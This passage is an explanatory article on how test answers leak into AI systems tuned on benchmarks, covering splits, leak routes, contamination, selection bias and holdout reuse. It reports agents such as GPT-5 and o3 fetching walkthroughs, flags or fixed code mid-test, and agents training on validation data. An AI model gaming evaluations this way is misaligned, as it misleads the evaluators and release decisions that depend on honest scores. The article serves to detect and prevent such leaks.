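# Tuning on part of a benchmark: how test answers leak into the system being scored, and how to prevent, detect and allow for it

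## What must be kept apart when a system is tuned and tested

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers. Developers run AI systems on it to measure an ability, such as fixing software bugs or answering questions about financial documents, and compare the systems by their scores. Many also use the benchmark to improve a system. They look at which tasks failed, change something, and run it again. Tuning on part of a benchmark means doing this with some of the tasks and then publishing a score from the same benchmark. This is common and often sound, but information about the right answers to the scored tasks can get into the system. The score then partly measures how closely the system was fitted to those tasks, and it tends to be higher than the system would get on new ones.

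### Tasks, checkers and splits

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a type of task plus a scoring rule that together stand in for something nobody can observe directly. GSM8K, for instance, stands in for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each task is one grade-school word problem, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the known answer. The problems are a sample from a far larger set that the makers could have written, so a score of 70% is interesting mainly as an estimate of how the system would do on the rest of that set. After tuning, that estimate may no longer hold.

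The checker, also called the oracle, verifier or grader, is the program or person that compares an output with the correct answer (the ground truth) and gives a verdict. In coding benchmarks it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and report pass or fail. About 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 17% use a language model as judge. Oracle information is anything that depends on the checker's ground truth, including a worked solution, a bare pass or fail, and a single pass rate over a thousand tasks, though the pass rate carries far less information.

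Splitting a benchmark means dividing its tasks into groups with different permitted uses, and each group is also called a split. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces what may be the first case to Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs. Around 1960, Bledsoe received a set of characters handwritten by fifty people. He built a recogniser using the characters from forty of them and tested it on those from the other ten. Developers now usually use three splits. They fit the system on the training split, compare candidate versions on the validation split, and run the best one once on the test split.

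A test split lets developers estimate a system's true success rate on tasks that did not influence the system. With *n* such tasks, the error in the measured score shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, however complicated the system is. Once a developer changes the system in response to test results, this guarantee no longer holds for those tasks. In a 1973 textbook quoted by Hardt and Recht, Richard Duda and Peter Hart called this "training on the testing data" and added that it often goes unnoticed until new samples turn up.

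### What tuning can change, and who does it

An optimiser is whatever changes the system in response to results. One example is a training algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Developers can also tune a system without changing the weights, by rewriting the prompt (the instructions the model receives with each task) or the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model that decides what happens next).

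*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of automatic prompt tuning. A program runs the current prompt on the training examples, collects the wrong answers, and passes them with the prompt to a language model that proposes revisions. The program scores the revisions on a validation set, keeps the best one, and runs it on the test set at the end.

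A person can do the same thing by hand. A developer reads ten failed tasks, notices that the system often leaves out units, adds an instruction to state them, and reruns the test. The developer is then acting as an optimiser, and anything in those ten failures can make its way into the system. This is common. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harness work was mostly manual until recently. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), people wrote the prompts for 79% of deployed agents, with or without a language model's help, and only 9% used automatic prompt optimisers. People usually keep no record of the test results they have looked at, whereas an automatic optimiser can log what it received.

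The words "training" and "validation" become ambiguous when tuning changes no weights. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, defines training data as data for fitting a system's learnable parameters, and validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and tuning its non-learnable ones. By that definition, tasks used to improve a prompt seem to be validation data, but researchers who tune harnesses call them training tasks. It is clearer to name the groups by what the optimiser may learn from them. The search set holds the tasks whose detailed results the optimiser may use to make changes. The selection set is used only to choose among finished candidates. The held-out test contains tasks whose results the optimiser never receives before the final score.

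Real set-ups do not always keep these fully apart. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite another agent's harness. This optimiser could read every search-set run in full. It could not see the content of the 50 validation tasks, but it received a short summary of the results: the accuracy in each round, the identifiers of tasks that its latest edit had fixed or broken, and how often the harness code raised errors. Because this summary steers later edits, the researchers warn that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy. The optimiser in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) receives every working-set question the system got wrong, along with the correct answer, so a rewritten prompt could simply contain those answers.

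Leakage occurs when oracle information about the tasks in the reported score reaches the optimiser before the system is scored. Giving the optimiser the answers to forty tasks is not leakage if those tasks don't count towards the score.

### Three meanings of "trained on a subset of the benchmark"

A developer who writes this phrase may have tuned on some tasks and reported a score on all of them, tuned on some and reported only on the rest, or tuned on the benchmark's validation split and reported on a separate test split from the same source. Readers need to know which, because the scores support different conclusions.

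Take a benchmark of 100 tasks, and suppose the developer drew 40 at random for tuning. The tuned system solves 80% of those 40 and 50% of the other 60. Reported on the whole benchmark, the score is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 32% + 30% = 62%.

The held-out score of 50% is the better guide to new tasks. The held-out gap is the difference between 80% and 50%, or 30 points. The whole-benchmark score exceeds the held-out score by the tuned share times the gap, which here is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. If the system solved half of all the tasks before tuning, then tuning added nothing that carries over to new tasks, but it still raised the published whole-benchmark score by 12 points.

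The 62% is accurate for those 100 tasks, and it is the right number for someone whose job consists only of them, but it doesn't predict performance on other tasks. The 50% is imprecise. With 60 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. More held-out tasks would narrow that range. A larger benchmark would still have the 12-point difference between the overall and held-out scores if 40% of its tasks were used for tuning and the gap between tuned and held-out tasks stayed the same. The random draw also matters, because a developer who tuned on the 40 easiest tasks would find a gap even if tuning had no effect.

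Reporting only on the remaining 60 tasks removes the 12 points, provided nobody looked at those tasks during tuning. Wang and colleagues, in their study of harness evaluation, tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. An automatic optimiser revised the harness using 45 tasks, and they chose among the resulting versions using 10 more and tested on the last 34. The average score over three models was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness. With 34 tasks and two runs per model, the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points, but it would probably have shown a large one. A score on the remaining tasks can't be compared directly with a rival's score on the full benchmark, because the rival's score covers a different set of tasks, which may be easier.

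It also leaves open whether the improvement depends on quirks that the whole benchmark shares. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example from OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. When one of these documents states a unit such as "millions", the next non-blank line begins a table 95% of the time. A harness that tells the model to look for units just above the table will do well on both tuned and held-out tasks, but may fail on documents laid out differently. In another test, they took a harness tuned on a software benchmark, kept the held-out tasks the same, and changed only the formatting of the issue text and the order of fields in tool output. The harness's gain over its starting point fell from 8.57 points to 3.81. With 21 tasks, that drop is about one task, so the result is better as an illustration than as a measurement. One response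 is to test on other benchmarks too. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) measures gains only on the held-out part of each benchmark, then on five benchmarks that played no part in the first stage of tuning.

The standard arrangement is to tune on a validation split and report the score on a test split. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), the search keeps the harness with the highest validation score, and the published figure comes from a disjoint test set. Statistically, this is close to tuning on part of a benchmark and reporting on the remainder, but the benchmark's makers have often fixed the split in advance. Every developer's score then refers to the same test tasks, and nobody can redraw the boundary after seeing results. The score still measures performance only on tasks from that source. In the *VERSE* experiments, Wang and colleagues tuned on Python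 bug-fixing tasks released up to February 2026 and tested on 108 tasks from the March release, then on 107 from July, most of them in other programming languages. Their best harness solved 42.3% of the March tasks and 37.7% of the July ones, against 39.2% and 29.3% for the strongest alternatives. This is decent evidence that the improvement was more than a fit to one batch of Python tasks.

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 90 studies of self-improving systems. They found that 90% reported some evaluation beyond the development tasks, counting studies where the separation was partial or unstated. Only 60% met the stricter standard of reporting a score on tasks that had played no part in any selection.

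### Contamination, and answers found during the test

Two other problems also put correct answers where they shouldn't be, and people often lump them together with tuning on a subset.

Contamination means that the benchmark's text was in the model's original training data, usually because someone had posted it online. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given one problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval, answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. The model reproduced 96% of the benchmark's problems this way. Counting every such item as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of four models. This adjustment is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items anyway.

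A careful split doesn't help if the model memorised the benchmark in pretraining. A model that memorised all 100 tasks may solve 90% of the tuned ones and 88% of the held-out ones. The gap nearly disappears, but neither score is a good measure of performance on new tasks. The optimiser can also introduce knowledge of the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect held-out scores on ALFWorld, a well-known set of simulated household tasks, even for types of task deliberately withheld from the search. The strong model proposing the harness probably already had knowledge of the benchmark and wrote it into the code.

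An agent can also look the answer up while taking the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, searched its own evaluation logs for this in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough or the secret string that proves a solution, and one in which the older o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, a since-retired benchmark of real software bugs, o3 twice fetched a later version of the code with the bug already fixed. This can happen without the optimiser learning anything or the model memorising anything, so it can affect even a benchmark newer than the model. *Glasseek* (2026), which concerns web-searching agents, calls looking answers up "external leakage" and memorising them "internal leakage", so the literature uses "leakage" more broadly than the definition above.

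Each kind of leak needs a different remedy. Keeping the search set separate from the scored tasks addresses leaks through tuning. Using tasks written after the model's training data ended addresses memorised answers, and controlling what the agent can access during the test addresses looking answers up.

### When the score feeds a release decision

Suppose a company will release an agent only if it can handle 60% of tasks of a certain kind. The system in the 100-task example would pass with a score of 62% but fail with 50%. In safety testing, the effect of an inflated score depends on what the test measures. If it measures dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, an inflated score makes the system look more dangerous than it is. It is worse to inflate the score on a test of refusing harmful requests, because the system then looks safer than it is.

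Safety tests need some tuning, because evaluators have to adjust prompts and tools to find out what a model is capable of, a process they call elicitation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, warns that without effective elicitation, testers may miss abilities the model has, or overfit and misjudge it that way. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test conditions. For high-risk systems that involve training a model, *Article 10* of the AI Act requires separate training, validation and testing data. The Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation to confirm expected performance before the system goes on the market. A 62% score that includes forty tuned tasks is hard to square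 with "independent". NIST has taken the more direct route of withholding the tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have had no chance to expose them to.

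## Listing the routes by which the checker's answers reach the optimiser

Before dividing up the tasks, a developer should list everything the checker produces and who or what reads it. Most leaks come from ordinary engineering, such as a helpful error message, a results file in a shared folder, or a retry loop that uses the checker's result to decide when to stop. These routes differ enormously in how much information they can carry, so this section first gives a rough way to measure that.

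### Counting the information

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a message with *M* possible values carries at most log₂ *M* bits. A pass count over *n* tasks has *n* + 1 possible values, from 0 to *n*, so it carries at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits. For the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a pass count carries at most about 6.5 bits, while a full list of passes and fails carries up to 89 bits. An optimiser that tests sixty versions and receives one pass count for each could get up to about 390 bits (60 × 6.5).

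| Route | Most it can carry in one run over 89 tasks | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in prompts or examples | The whole answer key | The text itself, in prompts and example files |
| Error messages and execution traces | Whatever fits in the messages | Run logs |
| Checker picks the best of ten attempts at each task | 89 × log₂ 10 ≈ 296 bits | Ten saved attempts per task, one reported result |
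| Checker halts the system when it is right, with up to two retries | 89 × log₂ 3 ≈ 141 bits | A call to the checker inside the retry loop |
| Pass or fail for each task | 89 bits | A results file that the optimiser can open |
| One overall score | 6.5 bits | A history of versions and scores |
| A developer's memory of failed tasks | No fixed limit | Often only the edits to the prompt |

These figures are upper limits. A pass count carries the full 6.5 bits only if all ninety values are equally likely, which they never are. If each new version nearly always scores within three tasks of the last one, there are about seven likely values, worth 2.8 bits, and sixty scores come to roughly 170 bits. Some of that is random variation, because a model that samples its answers gets different counts on identical reruns. Much of the rest is information the developer legitimately wanted. If one version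 crashes on every task and the next doesn't, the score jumps, as it would on any similar set of tasks. An optimiser could extract more by deliberately answering one task at a time, leaving the others blank and checking whether the count changes, but ordinary tuning doesn't do this.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard argument to turn the count into a guarantee. If all that an optimiser learns about the test tasks is one of *M* possible messages, it can end up with at most *M* different systems. For *n* tasks drawn at random, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every one of those systems has a measured success rate within

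√( ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n* )

of its true rate. Sixty pass counts on 89 tasks give *M* = 90⁶⁰, and at 95% confidence the formula comes to 124 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all. It doesn't follow that the score is 124 points too high, or even two. In their own set-up the formula does useful work. They had 5,000 validation examples in the worked case, and told the optimiser only whether each submission beat the best so far. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies, or 24 bits, and the margin is 4.7 points.

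Their experiments suggest that ordinary tuning needs very little of the information it receives. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude develop machine-learning models for eight datasets. Agents that received the single bit did at least as well on held-out data as agents that received full numerical scores. On the five classification datasets, the one-bit agents' validation and held-out scores never differed by more than 1.9 points. But those validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, so the result offers limited reassurance to someone with 89 tasks. In a deliberate stress test, the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several datasets, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often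 because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

One can also count bits in the finished system. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) measure a model by the shortest description that would let a referee reproduce its result. The referee knows everything the field knew when the test set was created, but nothing about the test set itself. Bertran and colleagues similarly gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 38 of 41 checkpoints, it matched the original agent's validation result to within 5% or beat it. A short note on the architecture and training settings was therefore usually enough to pass on the gain, however much feedback the original agent had received. This is a loose upper bound too, since 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could hold about 530 bits.

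### Answers copied into prompts and examples

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show the model what a good response looks like, and the benchmark is a convenient source. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested several models on the airline tasks of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using an agent from the benchmark's official code repository. That agent loaded its examples from a file that contained tasks from the test set. The researchers noticed only after spending about $1,000 on runs, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they discarded all of that agent's results. Comparing the text of the examples file with the test tasks should have caught this before the first run.

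Contamination leaves no such file to compare, so an outsider has to prompt the model and examine its output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses this method and counts 80% of GSM8K's test problems as leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) reports a more complete leak, involving an agent at the chipmaker Infineon. The agent extracts values, such as a sensor's supply voltage, from manufacturers' datasheets for electronic components. For each of the 25 values in the main benchmark, the checker uses a record containing the correct value, the page and exact text it comes from, the strings that a right answer must include, and the scoring tolerance.

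A code review late in development revealed two leaks. The program that assembled the prompt was copying the entire record into it, so the agent received the answer and the allowed margin of error. Anyone who read one prompt exactly as the agent received it would probably have spotted this. The second leak was in a free-text field meant to tell the agent which value to look for. Most of these descriptions paraphrased the answer, and several gave away the source page. Deleting the obvious fields from the prompt would have left this leak in place.

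To fix the leak, Ye and Lin replaced the copying step with an allowlist, a fixed list of the fields that may go into a prompt, so any field added to the record later stays out by default. They made both prompt-building programs use this step, rewrote the descriptions, and changed one item whose stated operating condition happened to equal its answer. Twelve automated tests now check that this setup still works. When they reran everything, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each extracted all 25 values correctly in all three repeats, so neither model had needed the leaked answers.

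A rerun doesn't undo decisions that people made while looking at leaky results. If someone had picked a confidence threshold because the leaky runs cleared it, the threshold would still be there after the rerun. Ye and Lin used the repository history to check which parts of the design came before the fix on 18 May 2026. They settled the rubric for classifying failures on 6 May, and between 5 and 12 May they settled the choice of values, the required strings and the minimum confidence the agent must report. Only the rules for detecting runs that pass without properly reading the datasheet came after the fix, on 22 May.

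To check the required strings, a second annotator derived them again from the datasheets, without seeing the originals or any runs. Allowing for differences in notation, the two versions matched on 21 of the 25 values and differed on two, and the annotator left the other two blank. The same check failed for the confidence thresholds because the instructions were ambiguous, though the threshold had decided the outcome in only one of 74 cases in the saved runs. The annotator's guide also leaked answers, because people writing instructions tend to use real examples, which here came from the answers. Its formatting example, "1.7", was part of the answer to one item, and an earlier draft had given away four answers.

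### Error messages and execution traces

A bare "fail" is hard to act on, so developers also pass on the error message or the whole execution trace, which records each step an agent took and what came back. Optimisers that search for better harnesses often read full traces. Much of this information is harmless, but a failed unit test commonly prints the expected value, which gives the answer to whoever receives the message. The leaked answer stays in the logs, where a search for known answers can find it.

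Messages like this almost led Canedo and Grama Chethan, in *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), to the opposite of their eventual conclusion. They wanted to know how a web service should respond when an AI agent sends it an invalid request. Their test service converted recipes under rules that a model would struggle to guess, such as requiring one particular brand of certified gluten-free flour. The agent had up to five attempts to send a valid request. One version of the service returned only a generic error. A second explained in plain English what was wrong. A third added a machine-readable suggestion containing the exact fix, which a real service would know and could choose to share.

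In early runs, the plain-English version did about as well as the one with suggestions, which would have meant that the suggestions were pointless. Canedo and Chethan then noticed that the plain-English messages also contained the fix, including brand names and precalculated amounts. They cut the messages back to a diagnosis, but the gap didn't widen as they expected because there was a second leak. For all three versions, the script that ran the experiment copied each task's description and success criteria into the prompt. These included the author's notes, such as one that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream.

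With both leaks closed, models did better with suggestions than with plain-English errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 60% of its 30 attempts with plain-English errors and 97% with suggestions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 47% and 87%. The older GPT-4o mini went from 50% to 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The leaks had helped the baseline more than the method under test, so they hid a real effect. More worryingly, Canedo and Chethan looked for the second leak because the result wasn't what they expected, and they might have missed a leak that pushed the result their way. They now run a script before each experiment, whatever the last one showed. It collects every fix from the service's own rules, adds a handwritten list of paraphrases, and searches for them in all the text the model will see, but it can't catch paraphrases that nobody thought to list.

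They trace the second leak to shared authorship. The person who writes the notes on a task often also writes the rules for what counts as correct, and parts of those rules end up in the notes. The descriptions in the Infineon benchmark seem to have the same problem.

### Letting the checker stop the run or choose the answer

A system that retries needs a rule for when to stop, and developers may be tempted to use the benchmark's checker because it is available during development. If the system retries until the checker passes its answer, it retries every wrong answer and never replaces a right one. This can be detected from the call to the checker in the code, or from logs in which tasks solved at the first attempt never have a second. An agent that stops as soon as its score would win a competition medal is also using the checker's results to decide when to stop.

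Using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising caused some confusion in 2023, when several papers reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that two of the methods did this. They tested self-correction with and without the correct answers, allowing up to two rounds of correction.

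| Model and benchmark | First answer | With true labels | Without labels, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA (trivia) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

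Without the labels, every gain became a loss. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed an answer, the change was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a mistake.

Blind guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's label-guided gain on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. Suppose a system starts at 75.8%, as GPT-3.5 did, and picks at random from the untried options whenever the checker rejects its answer. With two more picks from the remaining four, it would fix half of its mistakes on average and reach 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%. GPT-4 did worse than blind guessing, which would have raised its score from 82% to 91%. On GSM8K, a majority vote among six answers from a slightly earlier GPT-3.5 scored 85.3% without labels, about the same as the label-guided version.

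Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use true labels in this way, sometimes openly, to study correction separately from error detection. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gives small open models the checker's verdict that an answer is wrong, but not the location of the mistake. With the best method, Qwen-7B rose from 37.5% to 77.5% on a set of contest mathematics problems, a larger gain than one would expect from guessing. A majority vote over ten samples without a checker reached 60%. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, LLaMA-3B rose from 20%, which is below chance, to 63%, while voting reached only 23%. Elimination may explain much of this gain, since a guesser who never repeats a rejected option gets half of such questions right with one retry and three quarters with two. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole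 number up to 999, the same model rose only from 7% to 12%, well below the 28% from voting.

Today's agents may still be able to correct themselves. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which repaired a failed tool call or a missed instruction partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may also be easier to recover on. But these agents were responding to feedback from their tools, which they would also have in real use. Huang and colleagues made a similar exception for code, because users can also run a program and get feedback. Retrying against a checker is fair if users will also have that checker after release. A programmer with unit tests can let an agent retry until they pass, so a score obtained that way describes what the programmer will get. Someone asking a mathematics question usually has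 no answer key, so a score obtained by retrying against one doesn't describe what that person will get.

The same goes for letting the checker choose among several attempts. Developers have good reason to run each task more than once, because results vary, but keeping the best attempt and reporting it as though it were the only one inflates the score. A system that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. It is correct to report the 83% as pass@5, but not as pass@1. Pass@5 may be the more relevant number when a checker is also available in use, as in formal mathematics. If the logs contain five outputs for each task but only one score, readers should ask how the developer combined the outputs.

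### Task-by-task results and overall scores

Evaluation software commonly saves a result for every task, and an optimiser with access to the results folder can read them. Hiding the tasks doesn't fully solve this. An optimiser that learns which hidden tasks each edit fixed or broke, as in the *VERSE* experiments, can keep an edit that helps task 17 and drop one that hurts task 31 without knowing what either task is about. If the task identifiers refer to public bug reports, a model that remembers the reports may also know what the tasks are.

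Developers need some way to tell whether a change helped, so they can hardly do without a single overall score. But Hardt and Recht note that merely choosing the model with the smallest test error makes that error an underestimate, sometimes a substantial one.

*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) describes how overfitting can build up over a longer series of scores. A language model repeatedly rewrote the code that trains a predictor for Spaceship Titanic, a practice competition on the data-science site Kaggle. The predictor trained on 80% of the available data, and the other 20% served for validation. After each of 20 steps, the optimiser received four validation metrics and a line of advice that depended on one of them, which at the top level was "Excellent performance! Focus on preventing overfitting." The advice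 added no oracle information, because anyone with the metric could work out which line it would trigger. In the run that the paper plots, the code still came to fit the training data at the expense of new data. Each step trained the predictor from scratch, so the overfitting had built up in the code, an effect the paper calls meta-overfitting.

The use of overall scores is easy to trace if someone keeps a dated list of versions and the score each one received. An outsider can then at least count how many times the developer consulted the checker.

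### What a developer remembers

When a person does the tuning, there is often no such list. There is also no useful count of the bits leaked, because a developer who has read ten transcripts may have seen ten complete answers.

In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), the AI researcher Tom Silver argues that the problem has grown because so much tuning now happens in ordinary language. A prompt can take any number of rewordings, hints and examples, whereas a numerical setting such as a learning rate allows only so much adjustment. Silver took ten planning problems and reworded a prompt for GPT-4.1 until it solved 80% of them, then worked in the other direction until a prompt solved only 30%. The 80% prompt asks the model to narrate a story in which the actions unfold. The 30% prompt asks for a plan worked out step by step and includes a short example of the output format. Neither prompt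 contains anything that looks like an answer, and few readers would guess that the story prompt scored higher.

With ten problems, the difference is eight against three, and Silver stopped when the numbers came out as intended. The story prompt may be better in general, or it may just suit these ten problems. The experiment can't show which, and a reviewer who sees only the final prompt can't tell either. Publishing prompts, now standard in academic work, exposes a copied answer but not a hundred small edits that were each kept because the score went up.

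Silver recommends tuning prompts only on validation tasks and reporting as much of the process as possible, but admits to having no good way to write up "I varied the words until it worked". A version history with the score beside each edit would be a start. Silver also relays Nishanth Kumar's suggestion to have a language model paraphrase the final prompt and to report the scores for both versions. A large drop would suggest that the score depended on the exact wording. This test would not detect leakage from a developer who had read the failed tasks and added an instruction to state the units, because a good paraphrase would keep that instruction.

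## Calculating how far repeated testing alone raises a score

Suppose a developer writes sixty equally good versions of a prompt, tests them all and reports the highest score. That score is too high even though nobody copied any answers, because the winner is the version that had the most luck on those tasks. Selection bias is the amount by which the score overstates the winner's true success rate, and a short calculation gives its typical size.

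### The best of sixty equal versions

Take one version that solves a share *p* of all tasks of some kind, and test it on *n* of them, picked at random. A single result (1 for solved, 0 for failed) has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent results has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

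Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so at a true rate of 70% the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 89), or 4.9 points. A single measurement will often be off by that much, but the errors go in both directions and average out to zero.

The highest of *k* measurements doesn't average out. If all *k* versions have the same true rate, the top score exceeds it by the largest of *k* noise draws. Call that largest draw *M*, and treat the noise as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which is close enough for 89 tasks. For any positive number λ,

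e^(λ·E[*M*]) ≤ E[e^(λ*M*)] ≤ *k* · e^(λ²σ²/2).

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality. The right-hand step works because e^(λ*M*) is one of *k* positive terms, so it can't exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[*M*] ≤ (ln *k*)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln *k*)/σ, and then

E[*M*] ≤ σ √(2 ln *k*).

With sixty versions, the bias in the best score is at most 2.86 standard errors on average. For independent draws it averages 2.32 standard errors, or about 11 points, so sixty prompts that each solve 70% of tasks would typically produce a best score of about 81%.

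| Versions tested | Ceiling, in standard errors | Actual average, in standard errors | Bias with 89 tasks | Bias with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 2.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 7.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 60 | 2.86 | 2.32 | 11.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 15.7 points | 1.5 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions tested, and most of it comes from the first ten. Adding tasks reduces the bias more than testing fewer versions does, though halving it takes four times as many tasks.

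Repeated testing inflates the winner's score most when all the versions are equally good, because the winner is then the one with the largest noise draw. If one version is truly twenty points better than the others, it will nearly always win on merit, and its score will be almost unbiased. Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but reporting the score that made it the winner is a mistake.

### Similar versions have less room for luck

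The 11-point figure is based on every version having an independent 70% chance of solving each task. But real benchmarks have some easy tasks and some that no version can solve. Suppose every version always solves 47 of the 89 tasks, never solves 12, and has an even chance on the other 30. The expected score is 62 tasks, or 69.7%, close to the earlier 70%. Only the 30 uncertain tasks now add noise, with a standard deviation of √(30 × ¼) = 2.7 tasks, or 3.1 points. The best score among sixty versions is then about 7 points too high.

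The 4.9-point standard error was larger because it also included luck in the choice of tasks. If the benchmark's makers happen to pick more easy tasks than usual, every version's score goes up by the same amount, which doesn't help any version win. Selection bias comes only from noise that differs between versions. If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example with 30 uncertain tasks, ρ is about 0.6.

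Versions of one prompt are usually more alike than that, because they run on the same model and share most of their wording. They tend to pass or fail the same uncertain tasks together. If they all get the same results on 20 of the 30 uncertain tasks and vary independently on the other ten, the noise falls to 1.8 points and the bias to about 4. Bertran and colleagues credit Mania, Miller and colleagues with proving a version of this in 2019, namely that the limit on overfitting is tighter the more often the candidate models agree. The shared luck still affects the score, but because it isn't a bias, the ordinary margin of error, about 9.5 points either way for 89 tasks, has to account for it.

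Rerunning the winning version on the same 89 tasks gives an unbiased score if its luck came only from random variation between runs. But if the wording of its prompt happens to suit task 17 on every run, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score, and the developer will need new tasks to detect the inflation.

### Building on earlier results makes it worse

So far the developer has written all sixty versions before seeing any scores. For a fixed list like this, the number of possible systems in the formula that Bertran and colleagues use is just sixty, and adding more versions requires relatively few extra tasks. The developer needs about 390 tasks to be 95% confident that all sixty scores are within 10 points of their true values, and about 530 tasks for a thousand versions.

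This argument fails under adaptive reuse, when the developer writes each version after seeing how the earlier ones scored. The developer could have written an enormous number of different sixtieth versions, depending on the previous 59 scores, and the bound would have to cover all of them. In practice, the developer can now add up chance gains from many versions instead of just choosing the version with the largest one.

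*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a score through repeated testing alone. An entrant who knows nothing about a set of *n* yes-or-no questions submits *k* random lists of answers, keeps the lists that scored at least half, and takes a majority vote of those lists on each question. On average, the kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these slight advantages. The amount by which the score overstates the entrant's accuracy grows like √(*k*/*n*). If the lists were all chosen in advance and only the best one kept, it would grow like √(ln *k*/*n*). With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, a rough calculation gives a score of about 61% for the majority vote and about 52.6% for the best single list. On new questions, both would be right half the time.

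Repeated testing can also inflate the score of someone who isn't attacking the benchmark. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, kept the 500 strongest, and combined them into a simple classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes, which can seem like a sensible precaution.

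Seeing the results for each task makes this kind of accumulation much easier. In the earlier example of a benchmark with 30 uncertain tasks, the best of sixty versions scores about 77%. If each version's results are repeatable and an optimiser can see which version solved which task, it could write a harness that sends each task to a version that solved it before. That harness would solve 77 of the 89 tasks, or 86.5%, but it would probably do no better than the original 70% on new tasks.

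### Reusing test tasks with a guarantee

The obvious remedy is to collect new test tasks for every round, which is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout instead, with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout only through a program, which has a threshold (say 4 points) and a budget. For each version the developer submits:

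1. The program computes the version's score on the training set and on the holdout.
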